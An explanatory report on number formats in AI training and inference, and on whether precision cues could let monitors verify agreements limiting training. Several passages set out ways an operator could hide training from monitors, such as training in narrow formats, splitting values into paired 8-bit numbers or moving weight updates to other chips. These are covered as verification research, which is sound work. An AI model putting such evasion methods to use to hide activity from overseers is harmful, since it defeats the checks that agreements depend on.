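# Numerical precision as a sign of AI training, and how FP8 and FP4 training weaken it

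## Number formats and the steps of training and inference

Numerical precision is how finely a computer distinguishes one number from another. It depends on the number format, which is the way the machine lays out a number in bits. A format with more bits can cover a larger range of values, place them closer together, or both. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training finds the weights by running data through the model and adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. For years, training used 32-bit and later 16-bit formats, while inference could often use 8-bit integers. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) recounts that Google designed its first AI chip for inference alone, with 8-bit integer arithmetic, and introduced a new 16-bit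 format, BF16, with the second generation. Developers have since learned to train models with 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers, so much of the difference between training and inference formats has disappeared.

The difference between training and inference matters for rules on AI. Governments might agree to limit the training of very powerful models but want existing models to stay in service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to hold back unless they can check that others do the same. A ban on all use of AI chips would be fairly easy to check at a known data centre, because any activity there would break it. A rule that permits inference is harder to check, because the data centre keeps running and the same chips can do both jobs. The monitor, meaning whoever checks from outside what a set of AI chips is doing, cannot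 simply trust the operator's account, and a full reading of the operator's code and weights would expose secrets that companies and states guard closely. The monitor therefore needs an observable fact that goes with training and not with inference. That fact must remain detectable even when the operator tries to hide the training, which is how *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) poses the problem. Numerical precision is one candidate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists it alongside network bandwidth, power draw and chip utilization, but rates it unlikely to separate training from inference reliably.

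### How a format stores a number

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set the power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits after the binary point. The digit before the point is almost always 1, so the format does not store it.

The 8-bit format E4M3 has a sign bit, 4 exponent bits that determine the range of values it can represent, and 3 mantissa bits that determine how closely those values are spaced. For example, 6.5 equals 1.625 × 4, or in binary 1.101 × 2², and E4M3 stores it as sign 0, exponent 1001 and mantissa 101. The exponent field holds the true exponent, 2, plus a fixed offset of 7, so the format can represent negative exponents without a separate sign bit. The nearest neighbours of 6.5 in this format are 6 and 7, so any value between them must be rounded to 6, 6.5 or 7. In general,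 a format with m mantissa bits leaves a gap of 2^(E−m) between neighbours whose exponent is E. The gap doubles at every power of two, so the rounding error relative to the size of the number stays roughly constant.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Gap just above 1 | Bound on relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 2⁻²³ (0.00000012) | 0.000006% |
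| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 2⁻⁷ (0.0078) | 0.39% |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁴ (0.00006) | 2⁻¹⁰ (0.00098) | 0.049% |
| FP8, E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁴ (0.00006) | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| FP8, E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁶ (0.016) | 0.125 | 6.25% |
| FP4, E2M1 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| INT8 | 8-bit integer | 127 (lowest −128) | 1 | 1 | none: up to half a unit at any size |

The limits of the three wider formats come from *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the numerical behaviour of GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work), and *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026). The limits of FP8 and FP4 come from an industry standard, *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), and the rounding errors come from *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026). "Normal" values have full precision. Below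 them, each floating-point format has evenly spaced "subnormal" values that lead down to zero. Those in E4M3 go down to 2⁻⁹, and FP4 has only one, 0.5.

The two common 16-bit formats balance range and precision differently. BF16 has the same exponent field as FP32 but fewer mantissa bits, so a program can usually switch from FP32 to BF16 with no other change. FP16 has eight times finer spacing than BF16, but numbers smaller than about 2⁻²⁵ round to zero. The two FP8 formats, E4M3 and E5M2, involve the same tradeoff. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed both. It recommended E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes) and E5M2 for gradients, the error signals of training, which spread over a wider range. E4M3 reuses the codes for infinity and most of those for invalid results as ordinary numbers, which raises its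 largest value from 240 to 448.

INT8 has no exponent. *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024), a chip-design paper, notes that INT8 and E4M3 both have 8 bits, but INT8 has a fixed step of 1. E4M3 has finer steps below 8 and coarser ones above 16, growing to 32 near the top of its range. Floating-point spacing suits model values better because they tend to cluster near zero, with a few large exceptions.

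Narrow formats save energy, memory and time. Lemieux and Overton reproduce figures for one generation of chips in which an FP32 multiplication takes 1,310 femtojoules and a BF16 multiplication takes 210. Moving data takes far more energy, about 350,000 femtojoules for one 64-bit read from the memory beside the processor. Using numbers with a quarter of the bits cuts that traffic to a quarter, in both training and inference.

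### Quantization with a shared scale

Quantization means rounding values to a narrower format, usually after dividing them by a scale factor. Without the scale factor, FP4 would be nearly useless, because its only magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest is twelve times the smallest nonzero one, while the values in a real model spread over many powers of two. FP4 schemes therefore split a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) into short blocks and store one scale factor for each block.

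In a block of the four values 12, 4.6, 0.9 and −0.3, the largest magnitude is 12. The conversion rule in the MX specification takes the largest power of two that does not exceed this magnitude, which is 8, and divides it by the largest power of two in the element format, which is 4 for FP4. The scale is therefore 2.

| Step | First value | Second value | Third value | Fourth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
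| Original | 12 | 4.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Divided by the scale, 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Rounded to FP4 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Read back (multiplied by 2) | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The largest value is unchanged, the second loses 13%, the third gains 11%, and the fourth rounds to zero. Without a scale, 12 would saturate at 6 and −0.3 would round to −0.5. An outlier can also make the other values in its block less accurate. If the first value were 48, the scale would rise to 8 and the block would come back as 48, 4, 0 and 0. Short blocks limit the harm because an outlier affects only the values that share its scale.

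Two FP4 block formats are in common use. MXFP4, from the MX specification, has blocks of 32 values and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has blocks of 16 values and stores the scale in E4M3, which allows scales between powers of two but covers less range, so a further FP32 factor applies to the whole tensor. If the largest value in a block is 10, a power-of-two scale of 2 reduces it to 5, which is halfway between 4 and 6 and rounds to 4, so it comes back as 8. An E4M3 scale can be 1.625, close to 10 divided by 6, and the value then comes back as 9.75. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 uses 4.5. FP8 has more range than FP4, so a single scale for a whole tensor can be enough.

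Scale factors add little work to a multiplication. The chip multiplies the narrow values of two blocks pair by pair, adds up the products and applies the two scale factors once to the sum.

### Round-to-nearest and stochastic rounding

The example above used round-to-nearest, the usual default. It rounds each value to the closest representable number, and an exact tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. No other rule makes a smaller error on a single value, but over many values the errors can all have the same sign. For example, round-to-nearest turns each of a thousand scaled values of −0.15 into 0, so their sum is 0 instead of −150.

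Stochastic rounding chooses randomly between a value's two neighbours in the number format. A value x between a lower neighbour a and an upper neighbour b rounds up with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and down otherwise. In FP4, 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7, for an average of 2.3. Similarly, −0.15 becomes −0.5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so a thousand such values add up to about −150 after rounding, typically within 7 or so.

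A single error from stochastic rounding can approach the full gap between neighbouring values, while an error from round-to-nearest never exceeds half of it. Stochastic rounding does better in long sums. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the worst-case error of a sum of n terms grows in proportion to n under round-to-nearest, but with high probability only as the square root of n under stochastic rounding. The paper reports that in 4-bit training, developers therefore use stochastic rounding mainly for gradients, where a consistent bias does more harm than noise. They keep round-to-nearest for the forward computation, which training shares with inference.

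Stochastic rounding also adds little overhead. One method adds uniform random noise to a number and then rounds to the nearest representable value. According to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), Amazon's Trainium chips can do this with an overhead of less than 2% of a BF16 matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI300 have dedicated conversion instructions for stochastic rounding.

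### One linear layer in inference and in training

Most of the arithmetic in a language model takes place in linear layers. For each output, such a layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. A chip handles many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the inputs form a matrix X with one row per token and K columns. The weights form a matrix W with N rows and K columns, one row for each output. The output of the layer is

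O = X Wᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Inference needs this one multiplication per layer. The next layer takes O as its input, and the chip can then discard X.

Training starts with the same multiplication in every layer. At the end of this forward pass the program compares the model's output with the data and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. It then works back through the layers in reverse order. Each layer receives dO, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each output number moved slightly. Two more multiplications follow:

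dX = dO W

dW = dOᵀ X

The first gives the input gradient, which the preceding layer receives as its own dO. The second gives the weight gradient. It requires the input X from the forward pass, so training has to either keep X in memory until the backward pass or recompute it. The weight update comes last. In its simplest form, it replaces W with W − η dW, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Most optimizers, the programs that apply the update, also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight. These averages are called the optimizer state.

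A layer with two inputs and one output shows all four steps. Let the inputs be 2 and −1 and the weights 0.5 and 3.

- The output is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 3 = −2.
- Suppose the gradient that comes back is 0.4. The input gradient is 0.4 times the weights, or 0.2 and 1.2.
- The weight gradient is 0.4 times the inputs, or 0.8 and −0.4.
- With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 0.492 and 3.004.

BF16 cannot represent that last number, because the values it can represent near 3 are 1/64 apart. Training therefore usually applies updates to a copy of the weights kept in a wider format, called the master weights.

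Each of the three multiplications involves the same number of products, so training does about three times as much matrix arithmetic per token as inference. The chip also performs all three as the same kind of operation, with different matrices in different orientations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses banning the backward pass at the level of chip operations but says this may be impossible, partly because of this similarity.

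For inference, an operator can quantize a finished model's weights once and take time choosing the scales, because the weights no longer change. Training has to quantize weights, activations and gradients repeatedly as they change. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) draw this contrast in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*. A block scale factors out of a sum only if the block lies along the direction of summation. The forward multiplication sums over the K inputs, and the input-gradient multiplication sums over the N outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* that, with ordinary one-dimensional blocks, training therefore needs two quantized versions of the weights instead of the one needed for inference.

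### Operand, accumulator and storage precision

When developers describe a model as "trained in FP8", they usually mean that only the operands, the numbers that enter the large matrix multiplications, are in FP8. The format of these numbers is the operand precision. Shortening the operands gives the greatest saving, because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits it handles.

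Accumulator precision is the format of the running sum of the products, and it has to be wider than the format of the numbers being multiplied. Two E4M3 numbers have four significant binary digits each, so their product can have eight, and it can be as large as 448 × 448 = 200,704, which is beyond the range of FP16. BF16 could hold any one of these products exactly, but a matrix multiplication adds up thousands of them, and just above 256 the gap between BF16 values is 2, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Chips therefore commonly accumulate in FP32. They do so for inference as well, and the MX specification calls for an FP32 result from a general dot product of two vectors whatever the purpose, so a wide accumulator alone is not evidence of training.

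Storage precision is the format of values held in memory between operations. Weights, saved activations, gradients and optimizer state may each have their own format. Shi, who writes tests for GPU programs, also treats storage precision separately in what he calls a precision plan, which records the format of every stored result, the accumulation format of every sum and each point at which the program quantizes.

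The label "FP8 training" usually describes only the inputs to the matrix multiplications. In their FP8 experiments, Micikevicius and colleagues rounded those inputs to FP8 values and left the outputs in higher precision. Lemieux and Overton describe a similar arrangement as typical, with 8-bit weights and activations going into the multiplication while its output and the master copy of the weights stay in BF16 or FP32. FP4 training also keeps some values in higher precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with FP4 operands in most of its linear layers, and the chips accumulated in FP32. The optimizer's copy of the weights, the weight gradients and the optimizer state, which are needed for training but not for running the finished model, also stayed in FP32.

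## The argument that precision reveals training

A monitor might treat the wide-format numbers that remain in FP8 and FP4 training runs as evidence of training, but the step from a number format to an activity depends on four premises:

1. Training must compute or store something in a wider format than inference uses.
2. The inference that a rule permits does not use that format in the same way.
3. A monitor can observe the formats reliably.
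4. An operator who wants to hide training can remove the difference only at a high cost.

If training required the wide format and permitted inference did not produce it, a monitor could rule out training wherever the format was absent, and could treat its presence as evidence that an operator was doing something other than permitted inference.

### What governance researchers have claimed

Writers on AI verification have claimed much less than this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies could learn about a customer's workload without reading the customer's code or data. An appendix lists ten observable attributes, including "performance counters by numerical precision". Performance counters are circuits on a chip that count events such as executed instructions, so these would show how many operations the chip performed in each format.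 Heim and colleagues write that the counters could separate AI from most scientific computing and possibly from gaming, because low precision is common in AI, and that they would also directly measure how many operations a workload used.

For separating training from inference, the same table lists power draw over time, the steadiness of chip utilization, and changes in the weights held in memory. The entry on the precision counters does not claim that they could do this. According to the table, disguising the precision counters is possible and might cause "moderate" efficiency losses, while disguising power draw would cause "substantial" ones.

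*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives numerical precision a low feasibility rating in a list of "speculative differences" between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart note that developers have already trained large language models in low precision, citing FP8 training at Inflection AI, although people sometimes think training requires higher precision. In the same list, limits on the network bandwidth between groups of chips get a high rating, and power draw gets a medium one.

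Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that rely on other evidence: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, and three kinds of information from people. Estimates of how soon such systems could work differ. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says the division of computing power between training and inference can be verified now or in the near future. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. A cue that worked with existing chips would be useful in the meantime.

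### Evidence that would defeat each premise

One good counterexample would disprove the claim that training must always use a wider format than serving. It would be a large model, trained to normal quality, with no operand, accumulator or stored value wider than those used to serve it. The Inflection AI case does not establish this, because "FP8 training" usually describes only the operands, so training may still need wider storage.

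The claim is also relative, so a fixed threshold based on it will soon be out of date. The trade publication AIwire (2021) described an IBM chip optimized for 8-bit training and 4-bit inference, and noted that designers had demonstrated a 4-bit training format in 2020. Training on that chip still uses a wider format than inference, but a monitor looking for 16-bit operands would miss it. To use the relative difference, the monitor has to know which format the operator normally uses for inference.

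An ordinary, permitted service that uses the same format in the same role would disprove the premise about inference. Such evidence already exists for operands. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reports that most of the AI chips it covers perform best at inference in INT8, FP16 or BF16, and developers have long trained models in FP16 and BF16. However, the words "in the same way" could be read more narrowly, because inference can use BF16 weights without changing them, whereas training rewrites them after every step. Disproving this narrower version would require a permitted workload that also rewrites its weights.

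Observation can fail because of error, tampering or the absence of any noticeable sign. According to Heim and colleagues, existing tools can read the precision counters, but not easily when a customer rents a bare machine and controls all its software. They also warn that a cloud provider with close ties to an AI developer has unusually strong incentives to collude in false reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could instead issue signed certificates about their own activity, which would help only if the operator could not forge them.

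Even accurate counters might show very little. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 16 million tokens for one training step of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta. Each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token, or about 96 million per step, and updating the weight adds perhaps 10 or 20 more. If only the update ran in FP32, it would account for roughly one operation in 5 to 10 million, and the monitor would have to distinguish it from the FP32 operations used in inference.

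The premise about cost would fail if an operator could train in inference formats, at similar quality, for a modest extra expense. The operator could also run permitted inference in wider formats than necessary so that the cue appeared everywhere, but that wastes memory and energy on every query. Narrowing the training formats can save both, so developers have commercial reasons to remove the difference even when they have nothing to hide, which is not true of most other signals on the list. The "moderate" penalty in the table from Heim and colleagues therefore may not apply here, since making training look like inference would involve narrower formats, whereas making AI look like scientific computing would require wider formats than the work needs.

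Whether the extra cost of hiding training deters someone depends on who they are. Heim and colleagues suggest that the loss of efficiency could deter many forms of disguise when a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Scher and Thiergart consider violations by governments, which they judge could afford a 20% increase in cost. They think even doubling the training time might not stop a determined state.

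### A stronger version of the argument

No one appears to have published a defence of the full argument, but there is a better version than the one Scher and Thiergart reject. It is based on the master weights rather than the operands. Master weights have to record much finer changes than inference needs to represent. The sign of training would be this high-precision copy of the whole model, which the chips rewrite repeatedly. Inference doesn't need the copy, but training still keeps it when the operands are in FP8 or FP4.

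This version resembles another attribute in the table from Heim and colleagues, the modification of weights in memory. They rate it as difficult to circumvent because training has to change weights in memory to run fast, but they say it cannot currently be observed. Scher and Thiergart give it a medium rating and find it unclear how anyone would implement it. This version is stronger mainly because it relies less on precision, since a monitor who could watch billions of weights change would have evidence of training whatever format the weights were in.

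Precision might also help a monitor check an operator's declarations. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors receive temporary access to the code while an approved workload runs, for example inference with a 70-billion-parameter model quantized to 8 bits on 128 chips. The inspectors record measurements such as power draw, network activity and numerical precision, and train a classifier on them. They then need to see the code again only if the measurements depart from the pattern. The monitor needs to know only how this workload normally looks, not how training and inference differ in general. If the declared service uses 8-bit operands but many 16-bit ones appear, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. A hidden training run with 8-bit operands would pass this test, though it would still have to match the other measurements.

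### Chips limited by their number formats

An agreement could require chips that cannot train models, instead of monitoring general-purpose chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss making chips inference-only by limiting their operations. Some existing chips perform operations in a fixed order suited to inference and lack the operations needed for the backward pass. No one appears to have proposed using number formats to limit a chip to inference.

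The idea has some appeal. A chip with only 4-bit and 8-bit multipliers, and no circuits for updating 16-bit or 32-bit weights, could serve quantized models. Inspectors could check the design and the manufactured chips without having to follow every workload.

The main obstacle is that narrow numbers can be combined into wider ones. E4M3 rounds 6.7 to 6.5, an error of 3%. A program can store the remainder, 0.2, as a second E4M3 number, 0.203125. The pair adds up to 6.703125, which is closer to 6.7 than the nearest BF16 number. Multiplying two such pairs in full takes four 8-bit multiplications instead of one, but a chip without 16-bit multipliers could still do it. Heim and colleagues mention non-standard number representations as one way to hide training. The chip's designer also couldn't simply remove all wide arithmetic, because inference commonly needs FP32 accumulators.

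Scher and Thiergart expect a highly competent adversary to get around inference-only chips by sending some operations to other chips or by approximating them. The weight update would be an obvious operation to move, because it involves so little arithmetic. They estimate that developing and testing inference-only chips would take at least two years, and warn that making them sufficiently bad at training may be impossible.

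Chips sold for inference today may still be used for training. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that the Chinese company Tencent installed NVIDIA's H20 chips, which are optimized for inference, in a facility used to train a large model.

US export controls also take account of number width, but they use it to measure how powerful a chip is. The rules of October 2022 multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set a threshold of 4,800. A chip reaches that score with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The score does not indicate whether the chip's owner will use it for training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this measure with total processing performance.

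### Necessary features and engineering habits

Training and inference may use different number formats because training requires it, or only because engineers have had no reason to change. In the second case, a monitor can rely on the difference only until operators have a motive to remove it, and a ban on training gives them one. It is hard to show that training requires the difference, because when one training method fails in a narrow format, another may succeed. A mathematical reason that applies to every method is therefore stronger evidence than a series of failed experiments.

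IBM came closest to claiming that training requires high precision. Computer Weekly reported IBM's position that accumulating products in fewer than 32 bits risked severe instability in training and a loss of accuracy. IBM's researchers nevertheless suggested a theoretical approach to training hardware that uses much lower precision. Even if IBM's claim always held, it would not help a monitor much, because inference uses the same wide accumulators.

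Heavy use of operands in E5M2, the FP8 format meant for gradients, would look suspicious because ordinary inference computes no gradients, but a developer can use another format for gradients. A dependable cue would have to be unavoidable in training and absent from permitted inference.

### Suspicion and proof

How much a cue should change a monitor's mind depends on how often it appears in both activities and how common violations are. Suppose that 1 in 100 monitored clusters is secretly training. The following table gives the probability that a cluster is training if it shows each of four imaginary cues.

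| Training clusters with the cue | Inference clusters with the cue | Probability of training if the cue is present | Probability of training if the cue is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.9% |

With the cue in the top row, a monitor checking 10,000 clusters would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that are training and wrongly flag 495 others. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the same cue would be strong evidence of training. The cue in the third row is always present in training but also in half of inference, so its absence can rule out training, while its presence is only weak evidence of it. The bottom row describes a habit that most violators have dropped, so neither its presence nor its absence is strong evidence.

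Heim and colleagues warn about false alarms from workload classifiers in general. They cite classifiers that told ten AI model architectures apart with 95% accuracy, but caution that a 5% error rate may be far too high when the result is a report to a regulator. Most of the test data also came from workloads that researchers ran themselves on a few hardware configurations, so accuracy in real data centres could be lower. Under their proposed procedure, customers declare what they are running, the declarations are checked automatically, and uncertain classifications are investigated further. An unexpected number format could justify such an investigation. The operator might then show that the workload is a permitted service that runs in BF16 for accuracy. A finding of a violation would need other evidence, such as the code or a record of changing weights.

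## Why training used wider formats

In the mid-2010s, developers usually trained neural networks entirely in FP32. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017), a joint paper from Baidu and NVIDIA, showed how to do most of the work in FP16 without losing accuracy. Its method keeps the master weights and accumulators in FP32 and uses loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant so that small gradients do not round to zero. Each technique prevents a different numerical failure. A precision cue is an observable fact about number formats that is evidence of training. Whether a technique can serve as one depends largely on whether inference needs the same protection.

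Each training step in this recipe begins by rounding the FP32 master weights to FP16. The forward and backward passes use the rounded weights and store activations and gradients in FP16. The optimizer then applies the gradients to the FP32 master weights. Keeping both copies of the weights takes 50% more memory than keeping FP32 weights alone, but saved activations take up most of the memory during training, so storing them in 16 bits roughly halves the total. On six image classifiers, Narang and colleagues came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of FP32 training with the same settings.

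### Master weights and lost updates

Suppose a BF16 weight is 1.0 and the optimizer adds 0.001. The next BF16 value above 1 is 1.0078, so the sum, 1.001, rounds back to 1.0. After 100 such updates the BF16 weight is still 1.0, while an FP32 weight has reached 1.1. FP16 has finer spacing than BF16 and would get to about 1.098, but it would round away any update below about 0.0005.

Bao (*Stuck on "A"*, 2026) ran into this failure while converting a small language model to a different architecture. With weights and optimizer state in BF16 and a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight that started at 1.0 was still exactly 1.0 after 1,000 steps.

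Whether an update survives rounding depends on its size relative to the weight. In BF16, round-to-nearest loses every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and some updates up to 1/256, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026). In FP16, according to Narang and colleagues, updates can start to vanish when the weight is 2,048 times larger. An update can also be too small for FP16 to represent, whatever the weight. In a Mandarin speech recognition model, about 5% of the weight gradients were below 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive number in FP16, even before the optimizer multiplied them by the learning rate. Narang and colleagues trained that model on about 800 hours of speech, with and without an FP32 master copy of the weights. The model matched FP32 training with the master copy, but had an 80% relative loss of accuracy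 when the updates went straight into FP16 weights.

That experiment does not separate the effect of rounding the weights from the effects of other 16-bit operations, but Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did so in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*. They first trained BERT, a language model, with every stored value in BF16. Compared with 32-bit training, accuracy was 16% lower on the training data and 7% lower on the validation data. They then tested several models with the weights in 32 bits and all other values in 16 bits, and accuracy matched 32-bit training. Rounding in the forward and backward passes did little harm compared with rounding the weights.

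They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that tuning the learning rate cannot be relied on to solve the problem. The argument is short for a single BF16 weight. Let w\* be its best value, d its current distance from w\*, and η the learning rate. If the gradient is at most L times the distance, the update is at most ηLd. The weight itself is at least |w\*| − d in size. BF16 is therefore certain to lose the update when ηLd is less than (|w\*| − d)/512, which is the same as

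d < |w\*| / (1 + 512 ηL)

The weight stops moving once it is within about 2% of its best value if ηL is 0.1, or within about 16% if ηL is 0.01. Developers normally lower the learning rate late in training to settle closer to the best value, but here a lower rate makes the weight stop farther from it.

Singh measured the same effect in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These runs used AdamW, a common optimizer whose updates are mostly smaller than the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. At a learning rate of 0.00001, an update that small cannot change a BF16 weight larger than about 0.004, and 88% of the weights in the trained part of one model, SmolVLA, are larger than that. Singh trained SmolVLA and a second model, π0.5, once with most weights in BF16 and once with all weights in FP32, then counted how often each version completed a set of simulated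 tasks.

| Model | Learning rate | Success with mostly BF16 weights | Success with FP32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

In checks every 100 steps, rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights. The training loss still fell, so the developer had no warning. The gaps between the BF16 and FP32 models were largest at the low learning rates, where even the FP32 models were undertrained. At the default learning rate, SmolVLA's gap shrank to 4.2 points when the robot re-planned its movements more often.

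Large language models have had the same problem. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind trained its model Gopher with BF16 weights and later found that the weights in many layers did not register updates over many steps. Keeping an FP32 copy of the weights for the optimizer solved the problem. This setup performed as well as using FP32 throughout and ran 1.4 times as fast.

The master copy is the recipe's best candidate for a sign of training, since inference never updates the weights, but training can work without it. Narang and colleagues themselves wrote that not every network needs one, and *Language Adaptation on a Tight Academic Compute Budget* (2024) describes a case in which training with BF16 alone was good enough to adapt existing language models to new languages. It was also 39% faster than mixed precision on two GPUs, and mixed precision ran out of memory on a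 single GPU. Some developers omit the copy without meaning to. Singh found that 9 of 12 public codebases for robot models had a default or documented recipe that stored at least some trainable weights in BF16 with no FP32 copy.

Round-to-nearest can discard weight updates, so any optimizer that uses it on narrow weights can lose them. Keeping an FP32 copy of the weights is one remedy, but there are others. *ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most quantized training still keeps high-precision master weights, and proposes a way to remove them.

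### Loss scaling and underflow

FP16 turns a gradient of 2⁻²⁷ into zero, an error called underflow. If the program first multiplies the loss by 2¹⁰, the gradient becomes 2⁻¹⁷, which FP16 can store. After the backward pass, the program converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 2¹⁰, which restores 2⁻²⁷ for the update. Multiplying the loss once scales every gradient in the model by 2¹⁰, because each layer's input gradient dO W and weight gradient dOᵀ X are both proportional to dO.

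Narang and colleagues looked at the gradients of Multibox SSD, a network that finds objects in images. Many were too small for FP16, while much of the upper part of the format's range went unused. Multiplying the loss by 8 was enough to fix this. Gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ mattered for training, but smaller ones did not. The following table gives two detectors' average precision, a standard score for this task.

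| Network | FP32 training | Mixed precision without loss scaling | Mixed precision with loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 69.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Multibox SSD | 76.9% | training diverged | 77.1% |

The failure can take a long time to appear. Without loss scaling, a language model called bigLSTM trained normally for 300,000 iterations before it diverged from the FP32 run. Scaling the loss by a factor of 128 prevented this. The six image classifiers needed no scaling.

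The factor cannot be arbitrarily large, because any gradient pushed above 65,504 becomes infinite and ruins the weights it updates. NVIDIA's slides on *Mixed precision training of deep neural networks* put the range of FP16 at about 40 powers of two, and all the gradients that matter have to fit into it at once. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of language models, describes cases where they do not fit, because a few very large gradients force the factor down until others underflow. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during training. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method, which raises the factor after a number of steps without overflow and lowers it as soon as one occurs. When many chips train one model together, they all have to check for overflow and synchronize the factor before each update.

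Ordinary inference computes no loss, so it has nothing to scale. Loss scaling would therefore have been a reliable sign of FP16 training for a monitor who could see the program's operations. It would also have been easy to miss, because it adds little more than one multiplication at the loss and a check of the gradients.

### The move from FP16 to BF16

BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary. It has about the same range as FP32, so a gradient of 2⁻²⁷ is far above the smallest value it can represent. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues at Intel and Facebook tested this in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) by simulating BF16 on FP32 hardware. They trained models for image recognition, speech, translation, image generation and advertising without loss scaling, using the same settings and number of iterations as in FP32. The results were about the same. A German-to-English translation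 model, for example, scored 29.3 in both formats. Training in BF16 still used FP32 master weights and accumulators.

Hardware delayed the move from FP16 to BF16. In early experiments for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, training of a 104-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA V100 chips diverged beyond recovery. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the narrow range of FP16 as the suspected cause. The team later had access to A100 chips, which support BF16, and the final run in BF16 mixed precision did not have the problem. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes a model that still used FP16, with master weights and optimizer state in FP32. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) describes BF16 as the de facto standard for language models and reports that teams had found FP16 much less stable, even with scaled gradients.

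BF16's lower precision also causes problems. Lee and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model 188 times in BF16 mixed precision with different random seeds, and 18 of the runs diverged. None of 70 runs diverged in TF32, an NVIDIA format with the same range and three more mantissa bits. Small weight updates are also more likely to be lost to rounding, because the smallest update that can increase a weight of 1.0 is eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16. Switching from FP16 to BF16 therefore removed the need for loss scaling but increased the need for an FP32 master copy of the weights.

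Loss scaling had thus largely disappeared from the training of large language models before FP8 training became common, so a monitor who looked for it would have missed most of those models' training. It could return in reinforcement learning, for which Qi and colleagues recommend FP16 with loss scaling. In BF16, the program that generates text and the program that trains on it round differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same words. FP16's finer spacing shrinks this discrepancy, and common training software can switch to FP16 with a few lines of code. A developer who wanted to avoid this sign of training could stay with BF16.

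### FP32 accumulation and stalled sums

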